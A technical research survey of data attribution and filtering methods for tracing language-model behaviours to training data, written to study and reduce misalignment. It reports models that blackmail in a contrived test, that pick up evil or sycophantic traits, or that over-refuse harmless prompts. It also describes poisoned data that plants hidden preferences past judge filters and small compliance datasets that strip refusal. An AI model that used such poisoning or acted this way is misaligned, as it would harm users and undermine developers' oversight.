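The fine-tuning was also small. Only 49% of the LoRA model's answers were usable, compared with 98% of the official SFT model's answers on the same test. More SFT might teach behaviors that this model only partly learned, which would leave more for a filter to remove. But a dataset 100 times as large would probably contain more redundant sources for each behavior. Paulo and colleagues cite a study by Xiao and Aranguri (2026) in which filtering did reduce misalignment on production datasets. A test of 100 questions per behavior also cannot detect small reductions.

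The bold-text result is the least certain. A commenter on the post ran a quick replication with Claude's help and found that removing bold from the right documents did reduce the model's use of it. The commenter says Rosser and Lee edited only the coding data, while the post describes the edit as covering the training data in general. If documents with bold text remained, the model could have learned to use bold from them.

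The commenter also could not reproduce the reported rise in answers with bold text, from 29% before SFT to 96% after it. The commenter measured 69% before SFT, though a different set of questions may explain the gap. If 69% is right, most of the habit predates SFT, which supports elicitation, though the commenter's other finding suggests that SFT data still matters. Neither replication result is strong enough to settle the question.

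### Traits that survive an informed filter

Other researchers have produced diffuse support on purpose. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built instruction datasets that give a model a hidden preference, such as for a country or a religion, although the individual examples look harmless. They told a language-model judge exactly what to look for, which is an unrealistic advantage for a defender, but it flagged at most 5.8% of the examples, about as many as a judge flags by mistake in clean data.

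Filtering hardly changed the outcome. When the preference was for Catholicism, GPT-4.1 named it as a favorite in 66% of test answers after the informed judge had filtered the data, and in 64% after random removal of 10%. Rewriting every example with another model reduced the figure only to 44%. Draganov and colleagues suspect that models learn during pretraining to associate subtle patterns of wording with particular subjects, which would let a preference spread through text that never mentions the subject. They have not identified the patterns or tested whether human readers could spot them.

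In *Phantom Transfer*, models trained on comparable clean data almost never showed the preference, so it came from the poisoned data. Most of the OLMo behaviors, by contrast, also appeared after training on code alone. *Phantom Transfer* shows that support for a behavior can be spread across many documents and that careful readers can miss it, but it does not show that this explains OLMo's behaviors.

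Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail* (June 2026) describes an experiment that separates the effect of removing data from the effect of replacing it. The team studied two traits that Gemini 3 Flash acquires in SFT: doubting that the current year is 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. They fine-tuned the base model on 10,000 of OLMo's SFT prompts, varying which models wrote the responses. Both traits appeared with responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not with OLMo's original responses, which came from two other models. Because the prompts were the same, the traits had to come from the responses.

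The team then looked for the responses that caused each trait. For date confusion, they selected the 734 prompts where a response mentions a date. For blackmail, they selected the 540 prompts where a response involves role-play. Using OLMo's responses on the selected prompts and Gemini's on all the others removed the trait in each case. Dropping the selected prompts instead had almost no effect.

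Deleting a document makes the model fall back on what it has learned from the rest of the data in that kind of situation, while replacing the document gives it a different example to follow. Google DeepMind describes the effect of deletion as adjacent behavior leaking into the gap, and is unsure whether a persona or milder versions of the trait in other responses cause it. The team concludes that attribution, which normally estimates the effect of removing a little data, works well for behaviors that depend on a few examples and poorly for behaviors that any large subset of the data can cause. Replacing documents could still change this second kind of behavior, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* tests replacement on individually selected examples.

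For Rosser and Lee, this means that documents may have influenced the model even if deleting them doesn't change its behavior. The date prompts in the Gemini experiment clearly had an effect, but an experiment that only removed them would not have detected this effect.

### Deep Ignorance: filtering before pretraining

Filtering has worked well in pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on biology topics used as a proxy for knowledge about biological weapons. They did not use attribution scores. Their strictest filter deleted the 8.4% of pretraining documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words.

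The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about these topics when the test scored each answer separately, which kept them from comparing the options. They still performed well below the unfiltered model after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, but they could use the information when a prompt supplied it. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general abilities.

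Several differences from the OLMo experiment could explain the success. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start, so their models had not learned the material in an earlier training stage. They could also delete far more than necessary, because losing a few percent of harmless text hardly matters in a corpus of that size. Deleting a whole topic also removes indirect sources, from which Sindlinger and colleagues' models may have learned facts that the filtered text no longer stated.

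O'Brien and colleagues emphasize the difference between knowledge and propensities. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small part of the training documents, and a model can't work it out without them. A propensity, such as being toxic or trying to comply with harmful requests, doesn't require precise knowledge and can emerge from many kinds of text. They cite two other groups that filtered toxic or harmful text from pretraining data and found that their models were sometimes less robust to attacks.

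They offer this as a hypothesis, but refusal in OLMo does not fit it neatly, because refusal is a propensity and filtering reduced it. Emergent misalignment is also a propensity, and it vanished when Rosser and Lee removed all the finance documents. In both cases, the rest of the fine-tuning data (coding problems for refusal, ordinary conversations for misalignment) did not produce the behavior. A developer could check for this before scoring any documents by fine-tuning on an unrelated slice of the data. If the behavior still appears, removing the top-ranked documents will probably not eliminate it.

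## Four models: reweighting and rewriting the same examples

When deleting the top-ranked documents does not change a model's behavior, as happened for most of the OLMo 3 behaviors, the ranking may be wrong, or deletion may be a weak way to use the right documents. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* distinguishes between these explanations by ranking the examples once and then changing the same examples in several ways.

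The researchers fine-tuned four openly available base models (OLMo2-1B, Qwen3.5-2B, Gemma3-4B and OLMo2-7B) on the same 64,000 examples of the Tülu 3 instruction data. They studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. Most of their questions had no known answer or rested on a false premise. They measured the mean log-probability per token of short abstaining answers to 300 such questions, none of which were in the training data.

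They scored the training examples with EK-FAC and took the 1,600 highest-scoring and the 1,600 lowest-scoring, each 2.5% of the data. In one top-ranked example, the user asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the assistant declines. In one bottom-ranked example, the user asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the assistant confidently compares them.

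Each group then received four treatments, with a new training run for each:

- deletion;
- double weight in the training loss;
- aligned rewriting, which keeps the prompt and replaces the response with one of 80 generic abstaining sentences;
- opposed rewriting, which replaces the response with one of 20 generic statements of compliance, such as "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request."

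The researchers applied the same treatments to random groups of 1,600 and kept the order of the training data fixed.

### Abstention

If the scores are right, deleting the top-ranked examples should make abstention rarer, and doubling their weight should make it more common. Doing the same to the bottom-ranked examples should have the opposite effects. Neither deletion nor doubling reliably sustained this pattern. The effects were unstable during training, were not consistently larger than those of random selection, and sometimes went in the wrong direction.

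The researchers varied the weight on the selected examples and found no consistent relationship between weight and abstention. They also varied the number of examples from 800 to 3,200 and found no clear trend for deletion or double weight. In some cases, deleting more top-ranked examples increased abstention.

Rewriting had much larger effects, which generally grew with the number of examples. The table shows abstention recall, the percentage of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, after aligned rewriting.

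| Model | No change | Random rewritten | Top-ranked rewritten | Bottom-ranked rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Rewriting the selected examples beat rewriting random ones for every model, though only narrowly for Gemma's bottom-ranked group. Opposed rewriting lowered recall, again more with the selected examples than with random ones.

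But the models did not become much better at telling which questions to decline. Accuracy, the share of all questions on which the model correctly chose whether to answer or abstain, changed by less than 1.5 points in all eight conditions with selected examples. Rewriting OLMo2-7B's bottom-ranked examples, for instance, raised recall by 16 points but left accuracy at 70%, so nearly every additional correct abstention came with an additional wrong one. The reported figures imply that the model went from declining roughly 11% of answerable questions to about 25%.

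The researchers argue that the change is not indiscriminate, partly because F1, which combines precision and recall, rose more than it did with random rewriting. F1 is a weak test of this because about 45% of the test questions seem to be unanswerable, so a model that declined every question would have an F1 of about 0.62, higher than OLMo2-7B's 0.57 before rewriting. Their comparison across question types is better evidence. The gains were largest for unknown answers and false premises, the types used for scoring, while on questions with missing context the selected examples had no consistent advantage over random ones.

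### Safety refusal

The researchers repeated the experiment on OLMo2-7B, this time measuring refusals of harmful requests. The table shows scores on two benchmarks of harmful prompts (WildJailbreak and HarmBench) and two of harmless prompts (XSTest and the benign part of WildJailbreak). According to the researchers, higher is better in every column.

| Treatment | Examples | WildJailbreak, harmful | HarmBench | XSTest | WildJailbreak, benign |
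|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.516 | 0.644 |
| Deletion | Top-ranked | 0.784 | 0.825 | 0.472 | 0.696 |
| Deletion | Bottom-ranked | 0.784 | 0.825 | 0.516 | 0.664 |
| Deletion | Random | 0.763 | 0.806 | 0.600 | 0.640 |
| Double weight | Top-ranked | 0.779 | 0.816 | 0.536 | 0.604 |
| Double weight | Bottom-ranked | 0.784 | 0.863 | 0.544 | 0.644 |
| Double weight | Random | 0.793 | 0.853 | 0.524 | 0.656 |
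| Rewritten to refuse | Top-ranked | 0.880 | 0.859 | 0.252 | 0.764 |
| Rewritten to refuse | Bottom-ranked | 0.831 | 0.838 | 0.368 | 0.732 |
| Rewritten to refuse | Random | 0.795 | 0.844 | 0.504 | 0.684 |
| Rewritten to comply | Top-ranked | 0.334 | 0.416 | 0.252 | 0.288 |
| Rewritten to comply | Bottom-ranked | 0.471 | 0.584 | 0.420 | 0.348 |
| Rewritten to comply | Random | 0.346 | 0.631 | 0.444 | 0.308 |

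The scores predict that deleting the highest-ranked examples and deleting the lowest-ranked ones will have opposite effects, but the two deletions gave identical results on both harmful-prompt benchmarks. Deleting random examples lowered safety slightly more than either of these deletions.

Rewriting the top-ranked examples to refuse raised the WildJailbreak score from 0.792 to 0.880, while rewriting random examples the same way raised it only to 0.795. This is the ranking's clearest success in the safety experiment. On HarmBench, rewriting the top-ranked examples raised the score only from 0.841 to 0.859. The reported scores are consistent with a test of 320 prompts, in which case the increase is six prompts.

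Opposed rewriting had a very large effect, but on WildJailbreak, choosing the top-ranked examples added almost nothing to it. The score fell to 0.334 with the top-ranked examples and to 0.346 with random ones, and the bottom-ranked examples did less damage than random ones. So 1,600 promises to comply, attached to randomly chosen prompts, were enough to undo most of the model's resistance to these requests. But on HarmBench, the top-ranked examples lowered the score by 0.425, twice as much as random ones. On the other three benchmarks of harmful prompts, the top-ranked examples did more damage than random ones on two and slightly less on the third.

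Some of this damage may be superficial. The compliance templates contain no harmful information, and a model trained on them might learn to write an eager opening without giving the requested help. The benchmark scores alone don't show how often this happened.

The researchers report that aligned rewriting caused over-refusal, because the XSTest score fell from 0.516 to 0.252. They are probably right, but the scores for harmless prompts are hard to interpret. Training the model to comply also lowered XSTest to 0.252, which over-refusal cannot explain. The benign WildJailbreak score rose when the model learned to refuse and fell when it learned to comply, the opposite of what a helpfulness score should do. If that score is actually a refusal rate, refusals of harmless prompts would have risen from 64% to 76%, which supports the researchers' conclusion. The size of the increase in over-refusal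 is uncertain until someone checks how each benchmark was scored.

### What the original score leaves out

Rewriting an example removes one training signal and adds another. Koh and Liang derived the predicted effect of such a replacement. If $z$ is the original example and $z'$ the rewritten one, moving a weight of $1/N$ from the first to the second changes the measured output by

$$\Delta f \approx \frac{\mathcal{I}_f(z') - \mathcal{I}_f(z)}{N}.$$

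This works for a completely different response as well as for a small edit, because only the weight has to be small.

A ranking of the original data contains only $\mathcal{I}_f(z)$, the score of the original example. Suppose a bottom-ranked example among the 64,000 has a score of $-640$, and its abstaining version would have a score of 6,400. Deleting the example should raise the mean log-probability of abstaining by 0.01, while rewriting it should raise it by 0.11. Ten elevenths of the predicted effect of rewriting comes from a response that was not in the dataset when EK-FAC computed the ranking. A successful rewrite therefore doesn't confirm the prediction based on the original example's score, as the researchers acknowledge.

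The researchers computed scores for the rewritten responses, keeping the model, the target gradient and the curvature fixed. Scores rose in every group, and those of the bottom-ranked examples went from negative to positive. This is expected because both the new responses and the target answers are generic abstaining sentences. A more informative test would have been to add up the changes in score, divide by 64,000, and compare the result with the actual change in the log-probability of the target answers after retraining. The researchers report how often the models abstain but not this comparison, so the calibration slope is unknown for both deletion and rewriting.

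The failure of deletion therefore shows that the scores were not useful for choosing examples to delete. The scores may still have been accurate about the log-probability, since it can fall slightly without a visible change in behavior, as in the earlier refusal example.

The replacement formula provides one test of the original scores. For a given increase from the new response, aligned rewriting should work better on bottom-ranked examples, because it also removes a harmful signal. This held for abstention at the end of training in three of the four models. For safety refusal, however, rewriting the top-ranked examples to refuse gave the higher score on all five harmful-prompt benchmarks. The top-ranked prompts may have been more like the harmful requests in the tests, so refusals learned from them carried over better. If so, the prompt mattered more than the sign of the original score.

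### Finding places to intervene

A ranking can thus be useful even if the predicted effects are wrong. In a comparison of nine ways to choose examples for OLMo2-1B, selecting by the absolute value of the influence score worked about as well for aligned rewriting as selecting by the signed score. Both did better than TRAK, gradient products, gradient length, training loss and random selection. Aligned rewriting seems to work best on examples that are strongly connected to abstention, whether their current responses make abstention more or less likely.

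A plausible reason lies in the prompts. The researchers trained a linear probe on the model's internal activations to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions. By this measure, examples from both ends of the ranking looked much more like unanswerable questions than the average training example did. Suppose 4,000 of the 64,000 prompts are of this kind. Rewriting 1,600 of them would teach the model to abstain on 40% of such prompts. Rewriting 1,600 random examples would change only about 100 of them, or 2.5%. The other 1,500 abstentions would be on requests for code, recipes and so on, where the rest of the data teaches the model to answer.

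Selecting the examples with the highest probe scores worked less well than selecting by influence score for aligned rewriting, but about as well for opposed rewriting. Many of the examples with high probe scores probably had abstaining responses already, so aligned rewriting had little to change. Selecting by influence score also picked out prompts where the model was learning to answer when it should have declined.

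The comparison omits an obvious alternative: having a language model read the prompts and pick out unanswerable questions with confident answers. Google DeepMind's experiment with date prompts suggests that selecting by topic can be enough when the responses are replaced. If the language model's selections worked as well here as those based on influence scores, there would be little reason to compute the scores for this purpose.

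The rankings partly carry over between models, which would reduce the compute needed to use them. OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B shared 41.5% of their top-ranked examples and 49.5% of their bottom-ranked ones. When the researchers used the ranking from OLMo2-1B to choose rewrites for the three larger models, the effects varied in size but were generally well above those of random selection. Gemma again differed from the other models. Between 12.5% and 15.2% of its bottom-ranked examples were top-ranked for the others, which may be related to its reversed result in the abstention table.

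### Bayesian influence functions

An EK-FAC score describes the model at one point in training, usually the end, whereas deleting an example or doubling its weight affects the whole run. To compare original and rewritten responses at earlier points, the researchers used a method from *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026).

The method replaces the single trained model with a cloud of similar models. Let $\theta_t$ be the parameters at some point in training, and give every nearby $\theta$ the probability

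$$p(\theta) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_j w_j L(z_j,\theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta-\theta_t\|^2\Big),$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of example $j$, normally 1, and a larger $\gamma$ keeps the cloud closer to $\theta_t$. Raising $w_i$ makes models with a high loss on example $i$ less probable. If the measured output $f$ tends to be high in those models, its average over the cloud falls. Differentiating the average gives exactly

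$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[f]}{\partial w_i} = -\operatorname{Cov}\big(L(z_i,\theta),\, f(\theta)\big).$$

The method starts from the trained model, takes many small training steps with added random noise, and records the loss on a training example and the loss on a query at each step. If the two losses rise and fall together, giving the example more weight should lower the query's loss. Like MAGIC, the method requires neither an inverse Hessian nor a model at a minimum of its training loss.

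The classical influence formula approximates this covariance. If the model has one parameter, the curvature is $h$, and the two losses are linear with slopes $a$ and $b$, then the cloud has variance $1/(h+\gamma)$ and the covariance is $ab/(h+\gamma)$. This is the damped influence score with damping $\gamma$. When the losses are curved, the covariance also includes higher-order terms that the classical formula omits.

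Kreer and colleagues found that the method matched EK-FAC on CIFAR-10 but not on language. For Pythia-14M, a small language model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the method's best LDS from a wide search over settings was 0.110, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for the plain gradient product. They attribute this to the difficulty of sampling the cloud properly. On CIFAR-10, every method's LDS also varied a lot between seeds. This may be training noise, because they trained only one model per subset.

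In the abstention experiment, the abstaining responses scored higher than the originals throughout fine-tuning, whether the examples came from the top or the bottom of the ranking. Because the language-model results are weak, this evidence offers modest support. The researchers also used correlations instead of covariances, and correlations, like cosines, cannot be used to predict the size of a change.

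### Influence that changes sign during training

A training example can help at one stage of training and hurt at another. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025; also at ICLR 2026) shows this with a two-layer linear network that learns the features of eight plants and animals. The network first separates animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. While it learns the first distinction, the dog example helps it learn the sparrow, because both are animals. Later the dog example makes the sparrow harder to learn, because the network now has to separate mammals from birds. Leave-one-out retraining, with losses recorded throughout the run, showed the same reversal.

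They also removed the dog for only 100 of the 10,000 passes through the data, and varied when they did this. Removing it around pass 3,000 hurt learning of the cat the most, and removing it around pass 6,000 helped the most. A single score for the dog's influence on the cat would hide both effects.

Their explanation starts from a cloud of models split between an old solution $U$, with probability $\pi$, and a new solution $V$. The covariance between the losses of two examples is then

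$$\operatorname{Cov}(L_i,L_j) = C_{\text{within}} + \pi(1-\pi)\,(\mu_{i,U}-\mu_{i,V})(\mu_{j,U}-\mu_{j,V}).$$

Here $C_{\text{within}}$ is the average covariance inside each solution and $\mu_{i,U}$ is the average loss on example $i$ in solution $U$. Suppose $C_{\text{within}}$ is $-0.2$, and the new solution lowers the two losses by 2 and 1. At $\pi = 0.95$, the covariance is $-0.2 + 0.095 = -0.105$, so giving either example more weight raises the loss on the other. At $\pi = 0.5$, it is $-0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3$, so giving either example more weight lowers the loss on the other. Influence therefore tends to peak while a model is switching between solutions, and it can change sign as the switch begins and again as it ends. The formula describes an idealized Bayesian learner, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that its link to ordinary training is still a gap in the theory.

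The timing of the reweighting also mattered in a language model with three million parameters. The researchers studied induction, the ability to continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. They multiplied the weight of the relevant tokens by four for 500 steps, with the same initial parameters and data order in every run. Without this change, the attention heads responsible for induction formed at around step 7,000. Extra weight near the start of training delayed the heads or prevented them from forming properly. It had little effect when it began at step 2,000, and when it began at step 4,000 or 5,000, the heads formed sooner, as early as step 5,000.

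Such reversals could explain why double weight had no consistent effect on abstention. If an example increases abstention early in fine-tuning and reduces it later, doubling its weight for the whole run doubles both effects, and the total may be close to zero or have the opposite sign from the final score. The timing of the rewriting effects is compatible with this explanation. Rewriting top-ranked examples often produced a large early change that then faded, while the effect of rewriting bottom-ranked ones tended to build up. But one pass through 64,000 examples is only about 500 training steps, and nobody has shown that the four models go through distinct stages in that time. Doubling the weight of the same 1,600 examples in only the first half of the run, or only the second, would test the explanation.

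## Scoring data against a behavior direction

The abstention scores measured influence on short abstaining sentences, which are all similar. Malice is harder to score this way because two malicious answers may share almost no words, and a score computed for one of them partly reflects its wording. A model fine-tuned by Kowal and colleagues answered a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon, with asides about identity verification, privacy and free-speech laws. Ordinary influence functions traced this answer mainly to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Kowal and colleagues propose Concept Influence, which instead measures influence on a direction inside the model that represents the trait.

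### How the direction enters the formula

At each layer, a language model represents a token as a long list of numbers called activations. Some traits correspond roughly to a direction in the space of activations, so text with more of the trait has activations further along that direction. Chen and colleagues introduced such directions in 2025 as persona vectors. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes how to rebuild their vector for "evil" by generating 1,000 pairs of evil and helpful responses, discarding incoherent pairs and those that don't show the trait, averaging the activations over the response tokens, and subtracting the helpful average from the evil one.

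Write $v$ for the direction and $a(x,\theta)$ for the activations at one layer on a text $x$. The measured output is the projection of the activations onto $v$, which is differentiable, so it fits into the usual formula:

$$f_v(\theta) = v^\top a(x,\theta), \qquad \mathcal{I}_v(z) = -\nabla f_v(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta).$$

With this sign convention, a positive score means that more weight on example $z$ moves the model's activations on $x$ toward the trait.

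The formula still needs a text $x$. Kowal and colleagues sample answers from the fine-tuned model, have a language model rate them for the trait, and average the gradient over the five highest-rated answers. Using only the highest-rated answer made little difference. The method therefore depends on a few responses, and it can't run until someone has fine-tuned the model.

### Cheaper approximations

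Two faster scores work on the model before fine-tuning. Kowal and colleagues derive them from Concept Influence by leaving things out. Let $J_z$ be the matrix of derivatives of the activations on example $z$ with respect to the parameters, and $g_z$ the gradient of the loss with respect to those activations. By the chain rule, $\nabla L(z,\theta) = J_z^\top g_z$. Replacing the inverse curvature with the identity matrix gives

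$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) \approx -v^\top J_x J_z^\top g_z.$$

The product $J_x J_z^\top$ describes how an update that shifts the activations on the training example also shifts them on $x$. Setting it to the identity as well leaves $-v^\top g_z$. Training pushes the activations in the direction $-g_z$, and Kowal and colleagues replace this push with the difference between the activations on the training response $y$ and on the model's own response $y'$ to the same prompt $p$:

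$$v^\top\big[a(p,y) - a(p,y')\big].$$

This is the projection difference, which Chen and colleagues had already proposed. Dropping the model's own response leaves $v^\top a(p,y)$, the vector filter.

The vector filter and the projection difference can rank examples differently. Suppose response A has a projection of 3.0, and the model's own answer to the same prompt has 2.8. Response B has a projection of 1.5, and the model's own answer to that prompt has $-0.5$. The vector filter ranks A higher. The projection difference is 0.2 for A and 2.0 for B, so it ranks B higher. This makes more sense, because the model would have written something like A anyway.

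Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 seconds with the projection difference and 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence. The Concept Influence figure excludes the time spent computing the curvature.

The method is fast because it replaces $J_x J_z^\top$, the part of the formula that deals with generalization, with the identity. This assumes that whatever an example does to the activations on its own prompt, it also does on every other prompt. The assumption takes for granted the puzzling part of emergent misalignment, that training on insecure code or wrong sums affects unrelated questions at all. Replacing the push with a difference in activations is reasonable by analogy, but it isn't derived from the formula.

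### Retraining on half-misaligned data

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets: biased political opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and grade-school math solutions with mistakes. Half of each dataset was benign. They removed the examples that a method ranked highest or lowest, retrained, and had a judge score the new model's answers from 0 to 100 for evil or sycophancy.

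| Model | Trait | Which methods worked best |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Evil | Concept Influence on all four datasets |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | Projection difference on opinions and medical advice; it and Concept Influence beat ordinary influence throughout |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Evil | Direction-based methods beat ordinary influence |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophancy | Direction-based methods beat ordinary influence; the vector filter did well on opinions and medical advice |

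The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the math mistakes. A wrong sum doesn't seem evil, so its activations may not lie along the evil direction even if training on it makes the model worse. The two gradient-based methods did better on the math mistakes.

Insecure code gave the most striking result. The full dataset produced an evil score of about 1%, while training on only the most influential examples produced around 10%. (These are average scores, not rates. A score of 10 could mean that one answer in ten is thoroughly evil or that every answer is slightly so.)

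This result comes from concentrating data, not removing it. If the dataset has 10,000 examples, half of them insecure, and the selected 10% are all insecure, the number of insecure examples falls from 5,000 to 1,000 but their share doubles to 100%. The persona-features study cited earlier reports that broad misalignment depends on the fraction of bad data, so the doubling alone could account for much of the rise. Removing data could not have produced a comparable change, because a score of 1 can fall by at most 1.

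Kowal and colleagues compare the ranking methods with one another but mention no random subset of the same size. A random 1,000 examples from the whole mixture would show the effect of training on less data, and a random 1,000 from the insecure half would add the effect of training only on insecure code. Only a further increase with the top-ranked 1,000 would show that the scores identify the most harmful insecure code rather than just separate insecure code from benign code. Such an increase is plausible, since Paulo and colleagues found that bad advice varies in how much harm it does, but the jump from 1% to 10% doesn't measure that increase.

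OpenAssistant is a set of human-written conversations, of which 2% to 3% are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 and its score on a test of multi-turn instructions from 38 to 67. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction score and an evil score of 0.8. However, a random 5% is an important control here too, because the evil score rose with the amount of data and a random subset might also have scored well below 2.3.

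### Goodfire's edits to preference data

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, studied a behavior that nobody had planted. It compared OLMo 2 7B before and after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the accepted one more likely relative to the rejected one. Before DPO, the model refused requests such as writing false information about a competitor in at most 50 words. After DPO, it complied with that request 95% of the time, but still refused if the word limit was missing.

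To find the direction, Xiao and Aranguri started from 8,000 generated requests and kept the 150 where only the DPO model complied, and only when the request included a formatting instruction. For each one, they subtracted the activations on the earlier model's refusal from those on the DPO model's answer, then averaged the differences. When they added the direction to the earlier model's activations as a check, that model began to comply with harmful requests, but only those with a formatting instruction. This is good evidence that the direction represents the behavior and not just harmful topics.

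They scored each of the 378,000 training pairs by the cosine between this direction and the difference in activations between its accepted and rejected responses. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the subtraction removes much of what comes from the topic. Then they edited the data and repeated DPO:

| Edit | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
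| Swap the accepted and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair with a response from the four worst source models | 84% |

Removing 30,000 pairs ranked by the probe worked better than removing as many ranked by a language-model judge or an adapted version of LESS, though both did better than the probe at the smallest removal tested. Applying the probe took about \$30 of compute, compared with \$320 for LESS and \$500 for the judge. A probe had come second to a judge on Rosser and Lee's finance mixture.

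The percentages are changes relative to training on the unmodified data, not percentage-point changes, so a 63% reduction could be a fall from 40% to 15% or from 4% to 1.5%. Xiao and Aranguri also ran random removals, but the 63% doesn't subtract the effect of those. The last edit removes far more data than the others. Twenty models wrote the responses, and if they contributed equally, dropping four of them removes about 37% of all pairs, compared with 8% for the top 30,000.

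Swapping also provides a rough check on whether effects add up. At the start of DPO, swapping a pair exactly reverses its gradient, so any linear score predicts that a swap will have twice the effect of a removal. Removal had an effect of 63%, so the predicted effect of swapping was 126%, which is impossible. The actual figure was 78%. A linear score could still rank the pairs well, but it couldn't predict the right effect size for both edits.

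Filtering probably worked better here than for most of the OLMo 3 behaviors because this behavior was new. The model refused these requests before DPO, and the top-ranked pairs directly rewarded compliance with similar requests.

### Screening a dataset before training

Chen and colleagues reported a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moves a model along a persona vector and how strongly the model then shows the corresponding trait. Because that shift is only known after training, they also proposed projecting the training data onto persona vectors beforehand to flag suspicious datasets.

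Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, tested such projections on eight traits. They wrote increasingly wrong answers to questions about math, trivia, cooking and sports, and fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B separately on each level of wrongness. In math, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% after training on the mildest mistakes to over 60% after training on the worst. Projections of the data onto dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism, computed on the original model, also rose with the level of wrongness in every subject, so on these results the screen appears to work.

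They then held the falsehood fixed by building two datasets for each of 12 recent facts, both asserting the same false version. They generated one by instructing a model to assert the claim and never admit that it was false, and the other by describing to the model a world in which the claim was true. They left these instructions out of the training data. The instructed version caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, but the two versions had similar projections on every trait's persona vector. The projections reflected that the data was false, and in the earlier test the falser data also happened to be more harmful.

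How strongly the fine-tuned model still represented the true fact was a much better predictor of misalignment. For the instructed datasets, the two had a correlation of 0.96 across facts, excluding one outlier. But measuring this requires a trained model, so it can't be used to screen data before training.

Relying on one trait is another weakness. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* reports that the evil vector alone, used as a warning signal during fine-tuning, missed 15% to 17% of dangerous cases at a false-alarm rate of 8.4%. A monitor that combined seven traits struck a better balance between missed cases and false alarms.

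Even if average projection correlated perfectly with misalignment across datasets, we could infer little about the effect of one document. Suppose misalignment rises by 20 percentage points for each unit of average projection, and a dataset has 5,000 documents. Deleting a document whose projection is 3 units above average lowers the average by about 0.0006, so the predicted fall in misalignment is 0.012 percentage points, which is too small to check with any feasible number of training runs. The prediction also assumes that documents within a dataset differ in the same way as the datasets do, and it is the same whether the document is unique or has 50 near-copies.

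### Moving along a direction without changing behavior

A direction-based score can also correctly predict that training data will move a model along a direction, but wrongly predict how the model's behavior will change. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) took trait directions from sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many separate features. They chose 23 features that made a model misaligned when amplified, and ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated each feature. Fine-tuning on a feature's top 1,000 documents moved the model toward that feature in 21 of the 23 cases.

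Training on the documents did not produce the behavior. Models trained on the raw documents often produced something like web text instead of answers. Vetter and colleagues also cleaned up selected documents and paired them with suitable prompts. In the run with the most misaligned answers, 4.6% were misaligned and 32% were incoherent.

GPT-4o-mini then wrote new prompts and responses based on the same documents. Gemma 3 27B gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time after training on 1,000 of these examples, compared with 4.0% when the starting documents were random. The insecure-code result needs an equal-size comparison like this one. The comparison shows that the selected content mattered, but only after a language model had rewritten it as a conversation, a condition that ranking documents by feature activation does not reveal.

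In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), models trained on random examples ended up further along the trait probe than models trained on selected examples, but picked up a malicious behavior less often. The 10,000 examples that each of two scores ranked highest transferred the behavior at rates of 36.4% and 35.6%, while random sets of 10,000 averaged 31.3% over three seeds. Selection therefore added only 4 to 5 points. The final probe positions were 1.79 and 1.86 for the selected sets and 2.12 for the random sets, so ranking the subsets by probe position would have put them in the wrong order.

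### Order and size

Concept Influence is the only score in this section that gives a natural prediction of effect size. As with any influence score, dividing it by the number of training examples predicts how far the projection moves when an example is deleted. Kowal and colleagues tested only whether the score's ranking of examples was useful, and did not compare the predicted change with the projection after retraining.

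The Concept Influence paper reports that one group of training examples scored nearly 2,000 times as high under Concept Influence as the top group did under ordinary influence. This ratio can't be read as an effect size, because one score is in units of projection and the other in units of loss. Doubling the length of $v$ would double every Concept Influence score without changing the model. The projection difference and the vector filter have the same problem, and Goodfire's cosines discard length.

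Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* makes the boldest claim about size. It reports an $R^2$ of 0.9 between a forecast made before DPO and what the model learned. Goodfire sells the tool, and the announcement doesn't say which quantities went into the regression. If 0.9 is the fit of a regression line, it doesn't show whether the forecasts were the right size, because the fit would be the same if every forecast were ten times too small. The forecast is also for the whole dataset rather than for individual preference pairs.

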